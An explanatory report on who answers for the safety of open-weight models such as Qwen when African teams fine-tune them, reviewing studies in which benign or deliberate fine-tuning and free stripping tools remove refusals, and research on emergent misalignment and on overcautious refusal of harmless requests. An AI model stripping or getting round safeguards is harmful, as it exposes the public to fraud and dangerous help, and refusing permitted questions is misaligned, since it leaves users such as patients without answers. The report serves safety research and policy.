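# Who is accountable for the safety of open AI models adapted in developing countries

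## How does an open-weight model reach users in another country?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose maker publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with a suitable computer can copy, run and change it. Software teams in Africa and other developing regions increasingly build on these models instead of paying for access to the large American chatbots. Many come from Chinese companies, chiefly Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and DeepSeek. Others come from Google, Meta and OpenAI. A local team trains one of these models further on its own material and sells the result to a bank or a clinic. By then, organisations in several countries have contributed to the product, and the company that built the original model may not know the product exists. Who should answer for its safety depends a good deal on what each organisation can still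 see and do.

### Weights, and degrees of openness

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, calculates a likely continuation of a piece of text. Its weights are the learned numbers used in that calculation. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains and publishes the model, sets the weights by running enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusting them whenever it predicts wrongly. Training is expensive, but the result is a file. Eight billion weights, a popular size, take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 4 gigabytes if someone quantises them, which means rounding the numbers to save memory. A model of that size can run on one good graphics card. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than ten billion weights made up roughly three quarters of downloads.

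With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the weights never leave the developer's servers. Customers send their text over the internet and pay according to the amount. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but usually keeps the training data and code private. Strictly, "open-source" means publishing those too, so that outsiders can study how the model was made and even rebuild it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes a gradient from fully closed to fully open and notes that few developers are fully open. Ai2, an American research institute, is one of the few, and publishes its datasets alongside its models (Ai2, 2026). Journalists and companies often say "open-source" when they mean open-weight. The difference matters for safety because someone who has only the weights can test how a model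 behaves but cannot look up what it was trained on.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, to change its behaviour or add a skill. It needs far less data and computing than the original training. The fine-tuner can alter the model's weights, or leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small add-on file that shifts the model's behaviour when the two run together. Adapters suit a team with one rented graphics card. Either way, the result is called a derivative, and the published model it was made from is called the base model. A team can run the derivative on its own machines, so nothing users type has to leave the building.

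### One download, from end to end

Suppose a five-person company in Nairobi wants to build an assistant that answers hospital patients' questions in Swahili. Open-weight models often reach users in other countries through companies like this one.

Alibaba, for example, trains a Qwen model in Hangzhou, attaches a licence and uploads the file to an online repository. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the Qwen3 models of 2025 came out under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows broad use, modification and redistribution, whereas some earlier Chinese releases had restricted commercial use. The largest repository is Hugging Face, run by an American company of the same name. It had 13 million users and more than two million public models by the end of 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). Alibaba also runs its own repository, ModelScope.

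Individuals and small groups compress and repackage popular models, so the Nairobi company may not download Alibaba's own file. According to Hugging Face, developers unaffiliated with a company or university accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. The file may therefore come from a volunteer unknown to both Alibaba and the hospital. The company downloads it, trains an adapter on the hospital's leaflets and past patient questions, and installs the assistant on a server in the hospital. The hospital is now the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. The Kenyan state has had no natural occasion to inspect any of this, since the file does not go through customs.

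| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Alibaba) | Its own training data and tests; public download totals | What the model learns, the licence, whether to publish, later versions |
| Repository (Hugging Face) | Which files people upload and request, and what uploaders state about them | Whether a file stays on the site |
| Cloud host, if one runs the model | Traffic through its own servers, as far as its terms let it look | Whether the service runs, for whom and behind which filters |
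| Fine-tuner (the Nairobi company) | Its own training examples and test results | The choice of base model, the new training, any added filters |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Patients' questions, complaints, mistakes in practice | Who uses the assistant and for what, whether a nurse checks answers, the off switch |
| User (the patient) | The answer on the screen | Whether to act on it |

Once the Nairobi company has downloaded the model, Alibaba can no longer monitor its use, withdraw it or update it. Alibaba cannot see the queries because they stay in the hospital. Deleting the file from Hugging Face stops new downloads there, but every existing copy keeps working. If Alibaba's engineers find a fault, they can publish a corrected version, but someone in Nairobi has to notice it, download it, redo the fine-tuning on the new weights and test the assistant again.

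The maker of a closed model can monitor its use after release. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it watched for attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful uses, and kept customers' data for 30 days to study those attempts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this monitoring as a necessary second line of defense, since the company doubts that any developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to such attacks. An open-weight developer has no second line of its own, so it must train into the weights any safeguards it wants users to receive with the file.

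However, where a model runs can matter more than whether its weights are public. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026, Bloomberg) reports that Alibaba sells Qwen through its own cloud platform to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. If the Nairobi company rented the model there instead of downloading it, Alibaba would be the host as well as the developer and could suspend the service like any closed provider. People who use DeepSeek's free chatbot are likewise subject to DeepSeek's terms, even though the company has published the weights behind it.

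### How far the Chinese models have spread

Nobody keeps a register of open models in use, and the available figures measure different things. Downloads are the easiest to count. Lambert and Brand use Hugging Face's public data, which counts every request to the address that serves a model's files. By that measure, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion cumulative downloads to 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million. Downloads are a poor measure of users, though, because automated software tests fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts once. Lambert and Brand concede both problems but argue that the trend holds because every other indicator they have moves the same way.

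Estimates of each country's share of Hugging Face downloads depend heavily on method. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute 17.1% of all downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American developers. In March 2026, Hugging Face reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads. Growth between the two periods explains some of that gap, and differences in how the two counts treat the many models uploaded by individuals probably explain some of the rest.

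In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than three billion downloads for Qwen. Hugging Face had just published a figure of 2.045 billion for the year so far, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Rai reports the three billion as six months' downloads, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, presents it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope. *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, from the technology news site TNW, points out that Qwen is still far ahead on the Hugging Face figure. That figure is better for most purposes because Hugging Face counted the downloads itself.

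The number of derivatives is a better measure of who builds on what, and published totals for Qwen range from just over 100,000 to more than 300,000. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted over 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family proper, and over 200,000 when it included every model whose uploader had tagged it with the name Qwen. By August the narrower count had reached 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to a passage from a later Hugging Face report reproduced by Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm. Google came second with 82,506. That same week, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for its "ecosystem", a word it did not define in the statement Rai quotes.

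Even the narrow count mixes different kinds of derivative. An undated table on Hugging Face, probably from early summer 2026 judging by its total, breaks down 134,553 Qwen derivatives. About 94,000 are adapters, 29,000 are full fine-tunes and nearly 10,000 are quantised copies, which involve almost no new training. Lambert and Brand try to correct for this by excluding repackaged copies and anything with five downloads or fewer. On their count, Chinese base models accounted for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. All such counts rely on uploaders naming the base model, which some do not. They also miss derivatives that are never uploaded, and our Nairobi firm would have no reason to upload its own. The totals also do not show which country the fine-tuners work in.

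Actual use is the hardest to observe. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' queries to many models, gave Lambert and Brand traffic data for the ten most used open models each month. Chinese models' share of that traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in the 14 months to January 2026. The data cover only OpenRouter's customers and exclude models run on private servers.

There is less evidence for Africa. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, partly because the chatbot is free and needs no credit card, and partly because the Chinese telecoms company Huawei has promoted it there. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population and internet access, so they mostly reflect chatbot use and would largely miss an adapted model on a hospital server.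 Overall use of generative AI is also low. iAfrica, a South African news site, cites Microsoft's figures for early 2026, according to which 23.1% of working-age South Africans and 10.1% of Nigerians had used any generative AI product. The New York Times, in a passage that Human Progress reprinted, wrote that "thousands of developers across Africa" had turned to Chinese models within a year, but this is a journalist's estimate and is not based on a count of models adapted in Africa.

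### Why African developers choose them

Almost every account mentions price first. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, built JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases, by adapting a Chinese model with about a million legal files. He told Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) that this cost roughly $25,000, and that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million. The comparison is his own, and Xinhua is China's state news agency, but other reports also describe Chinese models as cheaper. In November 2025, African Business described start-ups paying $1,000 a month or more for foreign cloud services, and listed DeepSeek's price as $0.27 per million units of input text, against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Those prices are now out of date. A downloaded model has no fee per query, though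 its owner pays for the machine and for someone who can keep it running.

Firms that adopt Chinese models do not necessarily stop using Western ones. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, for coding, data extraction and some customer service, but keeps Western models for complex or sensitive work, according to *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a report by the French broadcaster RFI published on allAfrica.

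The second reason is control of data. A bank that runs a model on its own servers does not have to send identity documents or account records to a company abroad. Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, told the Kenyan newspaper The Standard in July 2026 that local teams can host the system themselves, protect sensitive data and fine-tune on material from their own field. He added that governments should still examine such models carefully, especially for data protection. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, lists much the same motives for adopters everywhere and adds the chance to audit a model.

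Language performance also affects which model developers choose. Wayan Vota, who writes about technology in development work, cites a 2025 review that found that language models meaningfully support only about 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. The makers of Sunflower, a Ugandan advice service for farmers, compared Qwen with models from Meta and Google and found that Qwen handled Ugandan languages best.

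For newer work, the same team has used Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a Carnegie Endowment article, attributes this to the smaller Gemma models needing less computing, fitting on a phone and handling speech as well as text, which matters where fewer people read. RFI reports a different motive, that the Qwen-based system had given answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system. Both may be true. More broadly, Munga thinks developers are choosing what China offers and would switch if an American company offered something better. Many developers have already chosen Google's models, which have more than 80,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. The accountability problem is much the same for a Gemma derivative in Kampala as for a Qwen derivative in Nairobi, since neither Google nor Alibaba can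 change a copy that someone has downloaded.

The remaining reason is fear of being cut off, as users of two Anthropic models were in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The export control directive took effect immediately, as the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal noted, and Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed the technique and found that it exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could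 also find.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access began to return the next day, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's (2026) *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, written for the German broadcaster DW. The interruption to Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, but nobody outside Washington could have known on 12 June that it would be so short, and an African clinic with a product built on the model had no one to appeal to.

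*Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026), written on the day the controls ended, calls access of this kind "a subscription with a kill switch". A model that a team has downloaded, fine-tuned and installed on a health worker's phone has no such switch. Vota does not claim that this makes anyone independent. Lelapa AI, a South African company that trained its own small model for five African languages, still rents its graphics cards overseas, and new base models and security patches will continue to come from abroad. In his account, the team's risk changes from losing a tool it already relies on to missing the next improvement. China could also cut off improvements. TNW reported in August 2026 that Beijing was weighing curbs on overseas access to the country's best models, which would stop new versions from reaching users abroad but not affect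 existing copies.

Developers cannot remotely shut down copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. This benefits people who build on open weights, since it protects a Nairobi hospital running its own copy from a shutdown ordered in Washington. But it also means the developer cannot shut those copies down if the model turns out to be dangerous, a drawback Vota does not discuss at length.

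### Misuse, malfunction and the duty to answer

Misuse is intentional harm, such as a fraudster using a model to write convincing messages in a bank's name, or an attacker using one to look for weaknesses in a hospital's computers. In a malfunction, the system unintentionally harms a person who uses it in good faith, as when the Swahili assistant gives a mother the wrong dose of a medicine for her child.

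Different parties can influence each of these risks. The fraudster can download the base model himself, without the Nairobi company or the hospital, so what he can do with it depends mostly on what the developer taught the model and how firmly it trained the model to refuse. The wrong dose depends more on local choices, such as which examples the company trained on, whether anybody tested the answers in Swahili, and whether the hospital lets patients act on them without asking a nurse. But a fault in the base model can also cause a malfunction two steps down the chain, as it did with the pro-Beijing answers in Uganda.

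Accountability also differs from liability. An accountable party has to explain and correct a decision when a regulator, a customer or the public demands it, while a liable party has a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. One party can be accountable and another liable. If the wrong dose traces back to a fault in the base model, the hospital may have to compensate the family even though it had no way to find the fault. Alibaba's engineers could explain the error and publish a better version, and the company might owe the family nothing. The five people in Nairobi could retrain the assistant, but they probably have little money to pay damages. An official who wanted the model out of service everywhere, as the US government wanted with Fable 5, would have to find every server that holds a copy.

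## What happens to a model's safety when it is fine-tuned?

The Nairobi company that adapts a Qwen model for hospital patients receives Alibaba's safeguards in the same file as everything else the model has learned. Training the model on leaflets and patient questions can weaken the refusals Alibaba trained into it, even if the new material is harmless. Researchers have known this since 2023, but they still disagree about how much safety a model loses in an ordinary adaptation, because in some experiments it loses almost none and in others it ends up answering three quarters of the harmful requests in the test.

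### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text, as described earlier, from material that usually includes information on poisons, fraud and breaking into computers. At this stage it will continue any text it receives and has no habit of refusing. In the second, developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, using a much smaller set of examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a written refusal. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers call the result alignment.

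The second stage is itself a kind of fine-tuning, so the Nairobi company does roughly what Alibaba did to the model, and its later training can override Alibaba's.

Refusal training also leaves the knowledge from the first stage in place. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this training as routing: the model recognises a harmful request, and the training directs it to refuse instead of answering. To test this, they gave extra refusal training to the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. Before and after the fine-tuning, they measured a margin at the first word of the model's answer to a harmful request. The margin is the highest score the model gave to any refusing word minus the highest score it gave to any complying word, so a positive margin means that the model is about to refuse.

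A language model calculates in layers, each working on the result of the one before. In the fine-tuned version, the score for refusing still rose through the layers, but the score for complying rose earlier and ended higher. When the researchers copied the final layer's result from the earlier version into the fine-tuned one, they recovered 96.9% of the lost margin between the two scores. The fine-tuned model still contained the information that should have led to a refusal, but its last steps no longer used it. By the researchers' measure, refusals had also become 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in one part of the final layer, while answers to science questions had become only 1.2 times as sensitive.

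Other researchers blame particular training examples that pull the weights against the safety training. To check this, Guo and colleagues ranked a set of harmless examples by how strongly each one conflicted with safety, then trained a Llama model on only the 100 that conflicted least. It answered 52.7% of harmful requests, against 76.2% after training on 100 examples chosen at random, so avoiding conflict prevented only part of the damage. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a Canadian team, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), found that novelty matters too. A small Llama model fine-tuned on its own answers to a set of questions was far less harmful than one fine-tuned on answers people had written to the same questions. The explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet shown which matters most.

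### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments that most later work builds on, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used Llama 2, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, graded every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

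Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20 in fees. In Llama 2, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred raised it to 80%. Another set of ten examples contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged it. Fine-tuning on it still raised the rate to 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and as high as 72.1% in Llama 2.

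The researchers then fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, to imitate what a well-meaning team might do. One pass through Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. Training in larger steps than the official recipe recommends generally made the models less safe. In every test with harmless data, safety fell more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. A bank that adapts a model for its customers would care especially about fraud.

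In these experiments, fine-tuning intended to make a model unsafe did much more damage than fine-tuning that weakened its safety by accident. Later research identified a third case, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The three cases need separate treatment because different people cause them.

### Deliberate removal

People can now remove a model's refusals without training it. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, showed this in May 2026. The FT used free software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its article reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version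 of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

The ten-minute figure applies to the Llama model. The nearest equivalent for Google is the software developer's claim to the FT that he removed the safeguards from the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The article gives examples of the altered models' answers but not the number of questions asked, so it shows that safeguards can be removed quickly but not how completely. It also does not establish that the answers were accurate enough to help an attacker.

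Google replied that the technique was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its open models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it withholds versions it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. These statements describe what the companies do before release, and neither company claimed it could do anything about the altered copies.

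The software's author says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which together have 13 million downloads. These are his own figures, and download counts overstate the number of users for the reasons given earlier. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also puts the number of uncensored versions on Hugging Face in the thousands.

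Some people now remove models' safeguards as a business. The technology site Gizmodo reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) that a start-up in Palo Alto had launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. GLM is the Chinese model family that the Nigerian insurance platform Curacel uses, and its developer, Z.ai, had released version 5.3 only the month before. A Chinese laboratory published the weights, an American company removed many of the safeguards, and a customer in Lagos or Lima could end up using the result.

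Some base models have weak refusals from the start. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that involve attacking computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards largely failed to impede the tests. DeepSeek's model refused occasionally but inconsistently, mainly when a task involved taking software apart to see how it works. AISI tested only cyber tasks, so its result does not cover requests about other subjects, such as weapons or self-harm.

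In the earlier terms this is misuse, and the Nairobi company has almost no part in it.

### Loss through ordinary fine-tuning

In the second case, the company's own training causes the loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the harmless-data experiment on newer models, using Qi and colleagues' test with another OpenAI model as judge. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered, averaged over two runs.

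| Harmless fine-tuning (Alpaca) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights changed | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights changed | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 100 examples, adapter only | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, adapter only | 44.8% | 9.1% |

Changing all the weights gave the worst figures, but it left some models hardly usable. After 5,000 examples, the Llama model scored 28% on a standard four-option knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%, so any team would have discarded it. The adapter version is more worrying because it scored 65.3% on the same test, close to the original's 68.6%, while answering nearly half of the harmful requests. A team that checked only whether its assistant still worked would have missed the problem.

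The Qwen model with an adapter, the combination our Nairobi firm uses, lost far less safety. This is only limited reassurance, because Guo and colleagues tested two models from one size class, in English, and their results don't show whether refusals hold up in Swahili.

Fraser and colleagues used adapters to make 150 fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model and a seven-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral. They trained each version on 14,624 examples and tested it on 440 unsafe instructions. When they trained on answers written by people, harmfulness rose substantially in every case. It is unclear which models they started from, because the paper describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the versions their makers released without instruction tuning. Some of the rise may therefore come from the models learning to follow instructions at all.

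The researchers also found that chance affects safety test results. Fine-tuning has random elements, such as the order of the training examples, which are determined by a number called the random seed. In the most extreme case, two models with the same base, data and settings but different seeds answered 73% and 82% of the unsafe instructions. A single model also got different results when the researchers repeated the test.

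These experiments all used models that researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead audited fine-tunes that people had published on Hugging Face. Eight were descended from a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights, and four from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. Han and Takahashi scored each fine-tune from 0 to 100 on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and general ability.

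The eight Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points on refusing harmful requests. One of them is the version Meta published before any refusal training, which arguably should not count as a fine-tune. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points. The Qwen group's average score on harmful requests rose slightly, but its score for answering harmless requests fell by 20 points. One Qwen derivative, adapted to operate other software, refused harmful requests much more often than its base model, but its score on harmless ones dropped by almost 30 points. Refusing harmless requests is also a fault in a hospital, where a mother who asks about a safe dose may get no answer.

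Individual models varied widely around the averages. A Qwen derivative for programmers lost 13 points on harmful requests and 16 on cyberattacks, while one of the Llama derivatives became safer on both. Han and Takahashi also read the uploaders' descriptions and found that neither the stated task nor a note about safety predicted how a model would score.

Several things could explain the gap between this audit's results and the 75% in the table. Guo and colleagues trained intensively on data with no refusals and reported what happened, whereas people who publish a fine-tune have usually kept one that works, and many use gentler methods. The audit also favoured well-documented models and covered only very small ones in detail. Its measure may also miss something, since a Llama copy whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original on harmful requests.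 The studies suggest that an ordinary adaptation usually makes a model slightly less safe and occasionally much less safe, and that nobody can tell which from the model's description.

An average score can mislead in the same way within a single model. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) starts from the premise that fine-tuning methods often limit the average loss over a set of test questions. Suppose a fine-tuned model responds to 950 of 1,000 harmful test questions exactly as before but no longer refuses the other 50. The average moves by five points, which sounds tolerable, but anyone who asks one of those 50 questions gets an answer.

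Two further findings are relevant to developing countries, where teams work with speech and cheap hardware. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three speech models on harmless recordings raised the rate at which they complied with harmful requests from single figures to as much as 87%. The researchers had selected the recordings behind the 87% figure for their effect, so a random set would probably raise the rate less. Compressing a model to run on cheap hardware may also weaken its safety. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and others in which rounding a model's weights to two bits each left it easier to subvert than rounding them to four or eight.

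### Harm that spreads beyond the training topic

In the third case, called emergent misalignment, a team trains a model on one narrow kind of bad answer and the model starts behaving badly in other areas. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Fine-tuning can make a model much less safe. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and worsened its performance on a separate test of honesty.

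Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both with over 200 billion weights, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The effect was stronger in bigger models. Dickson (2025), as cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found that well under 1% of answers were misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, with no clear trend by model size.

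Smaller models also seem to be at risk, so a five-person company probably can't ignore the problem just because it can't afford to fine-tune a model of that size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour instead of a single rate. The largest shift by far was in Ministral 3, a model with only 14 billion weights, followed by the same Llama 3.3. Which model a team picks, and which bad behaviour it tests for, seem to matter at least as much as size.

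This also happens only if the training data is bad, and a hospital's printed leaflets are not. Its past patient conversations could be, if they include careless advice. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Bowen and others showing that even a small share of harmful examples in otherwise harmless data damages a model's safety, so the Nairobi company has good reason to have a nurse read the old conversations before it trains on them.

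*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also describes a simple precaution, which is to stop training earlier. The models learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping earlier avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance. To do this, a team has to save copies of the model during training and test how they behave outside the task as well as how well they perform it.

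### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusals are a thin layer over knowledge that stays in the weights, the obvious remedy is to filter the first-stage training text so that the model never learns, for example, how to make a nerve agent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) made the case for this, and OpenAI used a version of it for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In theory, someone who strips the refusals from such a model would uncover nothing dangerous.

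Users can still strip a model's refusals, and Özcan and her co-authors count hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss. That count does not show whether filtering the training data worked, because filtering is meant to limit what those versions know. Qi and colleagues expected filtering to reduce the scope and severity of harmful behaviour but not to prevent it, because a model can generalise from innocent material. Kawin Ethayarajh, of the University of Chicago's business school, told the FT that a model never trained on dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to recognise malicious use.

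Filtering the first-stage data does not seem to stop emergent misalignment either. Tice and colleagues (2026), again as cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained models on four different selections of that data and then fine-tuned them narrowly. All four showed emergent misalignment, including the one that had behaved best before fine-tuning.

Filtering also targets misuse, mainly a few extreme kinds. It cannot remove everything useful to a fraudster, because a fraudulent bank letter looks much like a real one. It also does not prevent mistakes, such as a model giving the wrong dose of a drug. But unlike the other remedies here, it takes effect before release and does not depend on anyone downstream, which is an advantage for the developer.

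### Safeguards built to survive retraining

The simplest way to try to keep a model safe through fine-tuning is to do more refusal training before release. Guo and colleagues tried this with 256 and 10,000 extra safety examples, and both amounts reduced the share of harmful test requests that each model answered from a few percent to zero. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples answered 85.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary version and 59.6% for the version with 10,000. Both Qwen versions with extra safety training did slightly worse than the ordinary one. A perfect score before release therefore did not indicate how safe a model would be after fine-tuning.

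Other methods change how the fine-tuner trains. One is to use an adapter, which the table shows preserved the safeguards in both models at 100 examples, but at 5,000 failed in Llama and mostly worked in Qwen. Guo and colleagues also tried a training method designed to avoid fragile solutions. It reduced the damage at 100 examples, but at 5,000 both models answered over 60% of harmful requests. A third method, SafeLoRA, compares the base model before and after its safety training and pulls an adapter's changes back towards the direction of that training when they stray too far. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that SafeLoRA needs no extra data, but the fine-tuner must have both versions of the base model. All these methods help only a fine-tuner who wants to keep the safeguards.

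More ambitious methods are designed to make a model resist tampering even by someone determined to remove its safeguards, or to erase dangerous knowledge after training. Özcan and her co-authors report that critics have found these methods either weaken useful abilities or can be circumvented, but say it is too early to dismiss them. For models already in circulation, AISI judges that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training.

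### Repeating the safety training

A fine-tuner can also restore some of the refusals. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of proper refusals into the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the data contained 100 harmful examples, adding 100 refusals cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23%. With the harmless Alpaca data, adding 500 refusals cut it from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 gave no further improvement. The rate stayed above the model's original 5.5% in every case.

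Guo and colleagues had much better results by adding the refusals after fine-tuning. When 100 harmless examples had damaged a model's safety, ten safety examples were enough to stop it answering harmful requests again, and 50 were enough after 5,000 harmless examples. This fits their account of why refusals fail, since the model has to relearn only when to refuse. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument that safety examples limit the loss of safety.

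The repair needs only ten examples, so it is hard to see why a professional fine-tuner would skip it. But a score of zero on one English test of harmful requests does not prove that a model is safe. The general-knowledge tests that Guo and colleagues also ran would not show whether the repaired models had begun to refuse harmless questions, as the Qwen derivatives in the public audit did.

Han and Takahashi's own remedy needs no training. They calculate, once for each base model, the change in the weights associated with refusing, and package it as a small add-on that works on any derivative of that base. On the Llama group, it raised the score for harmful requests by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. Across all four scores, it recovered only about 55% of the loss for Llama and 36% for Qwen, because some of the gain in refusing harmful requests was offset by worse handling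 of harmless ones and lower general ability. The questions used to build the add-on came from the same collections as the test questions, which probably inflates the results. A small company could easily use such an add-on if somebody built and tested one for Swahili. However, anyone could also remove it, and the researchers do not claim that it protects against a determined attacker.

### Which file did anyone test?

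A safety test applies to the model file that was tested. When Alibaba tests a Qwen model and publishes the result, it establishes something about that model but very little about the 151,448 derivatives that Hugging Face counted in August 2026. The Fraser experiments with different random seeds show that even a fine-tuner who repeats someone else's recipe, with the same base model and data, cannot rely on the earlier test.

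A regulator also cannot judge the risk by the size of the change. Fine-tuning on 100 examples takes very little computing, but in Guo's experiments it did about as much damage as fine-tuning on 5,000 when the researchers changed all the weights. European guidance, however, uses the amount of computing behind a modification to decide whether the fine-tuner takes on a provider's duties. Screening the training data cannot replace testing either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that tools that look for toxic text find nothing to flag in harmless examples.

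The fine-tuner is the first party able to test the finished assistant. The tests used by Qi and colleagues and by Fraser and colleagues have 330 and 440 questions, and a five-person company can run them in an afternoon on the machine that will serve the patients. Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-meaning developers do not know about the problem. Not knowing was a fair excuse for a small firm in 2023 but is less convincing now. Still, nobody is obliged to tell the firm, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that standard evaluations often miss this kind of safety loss.

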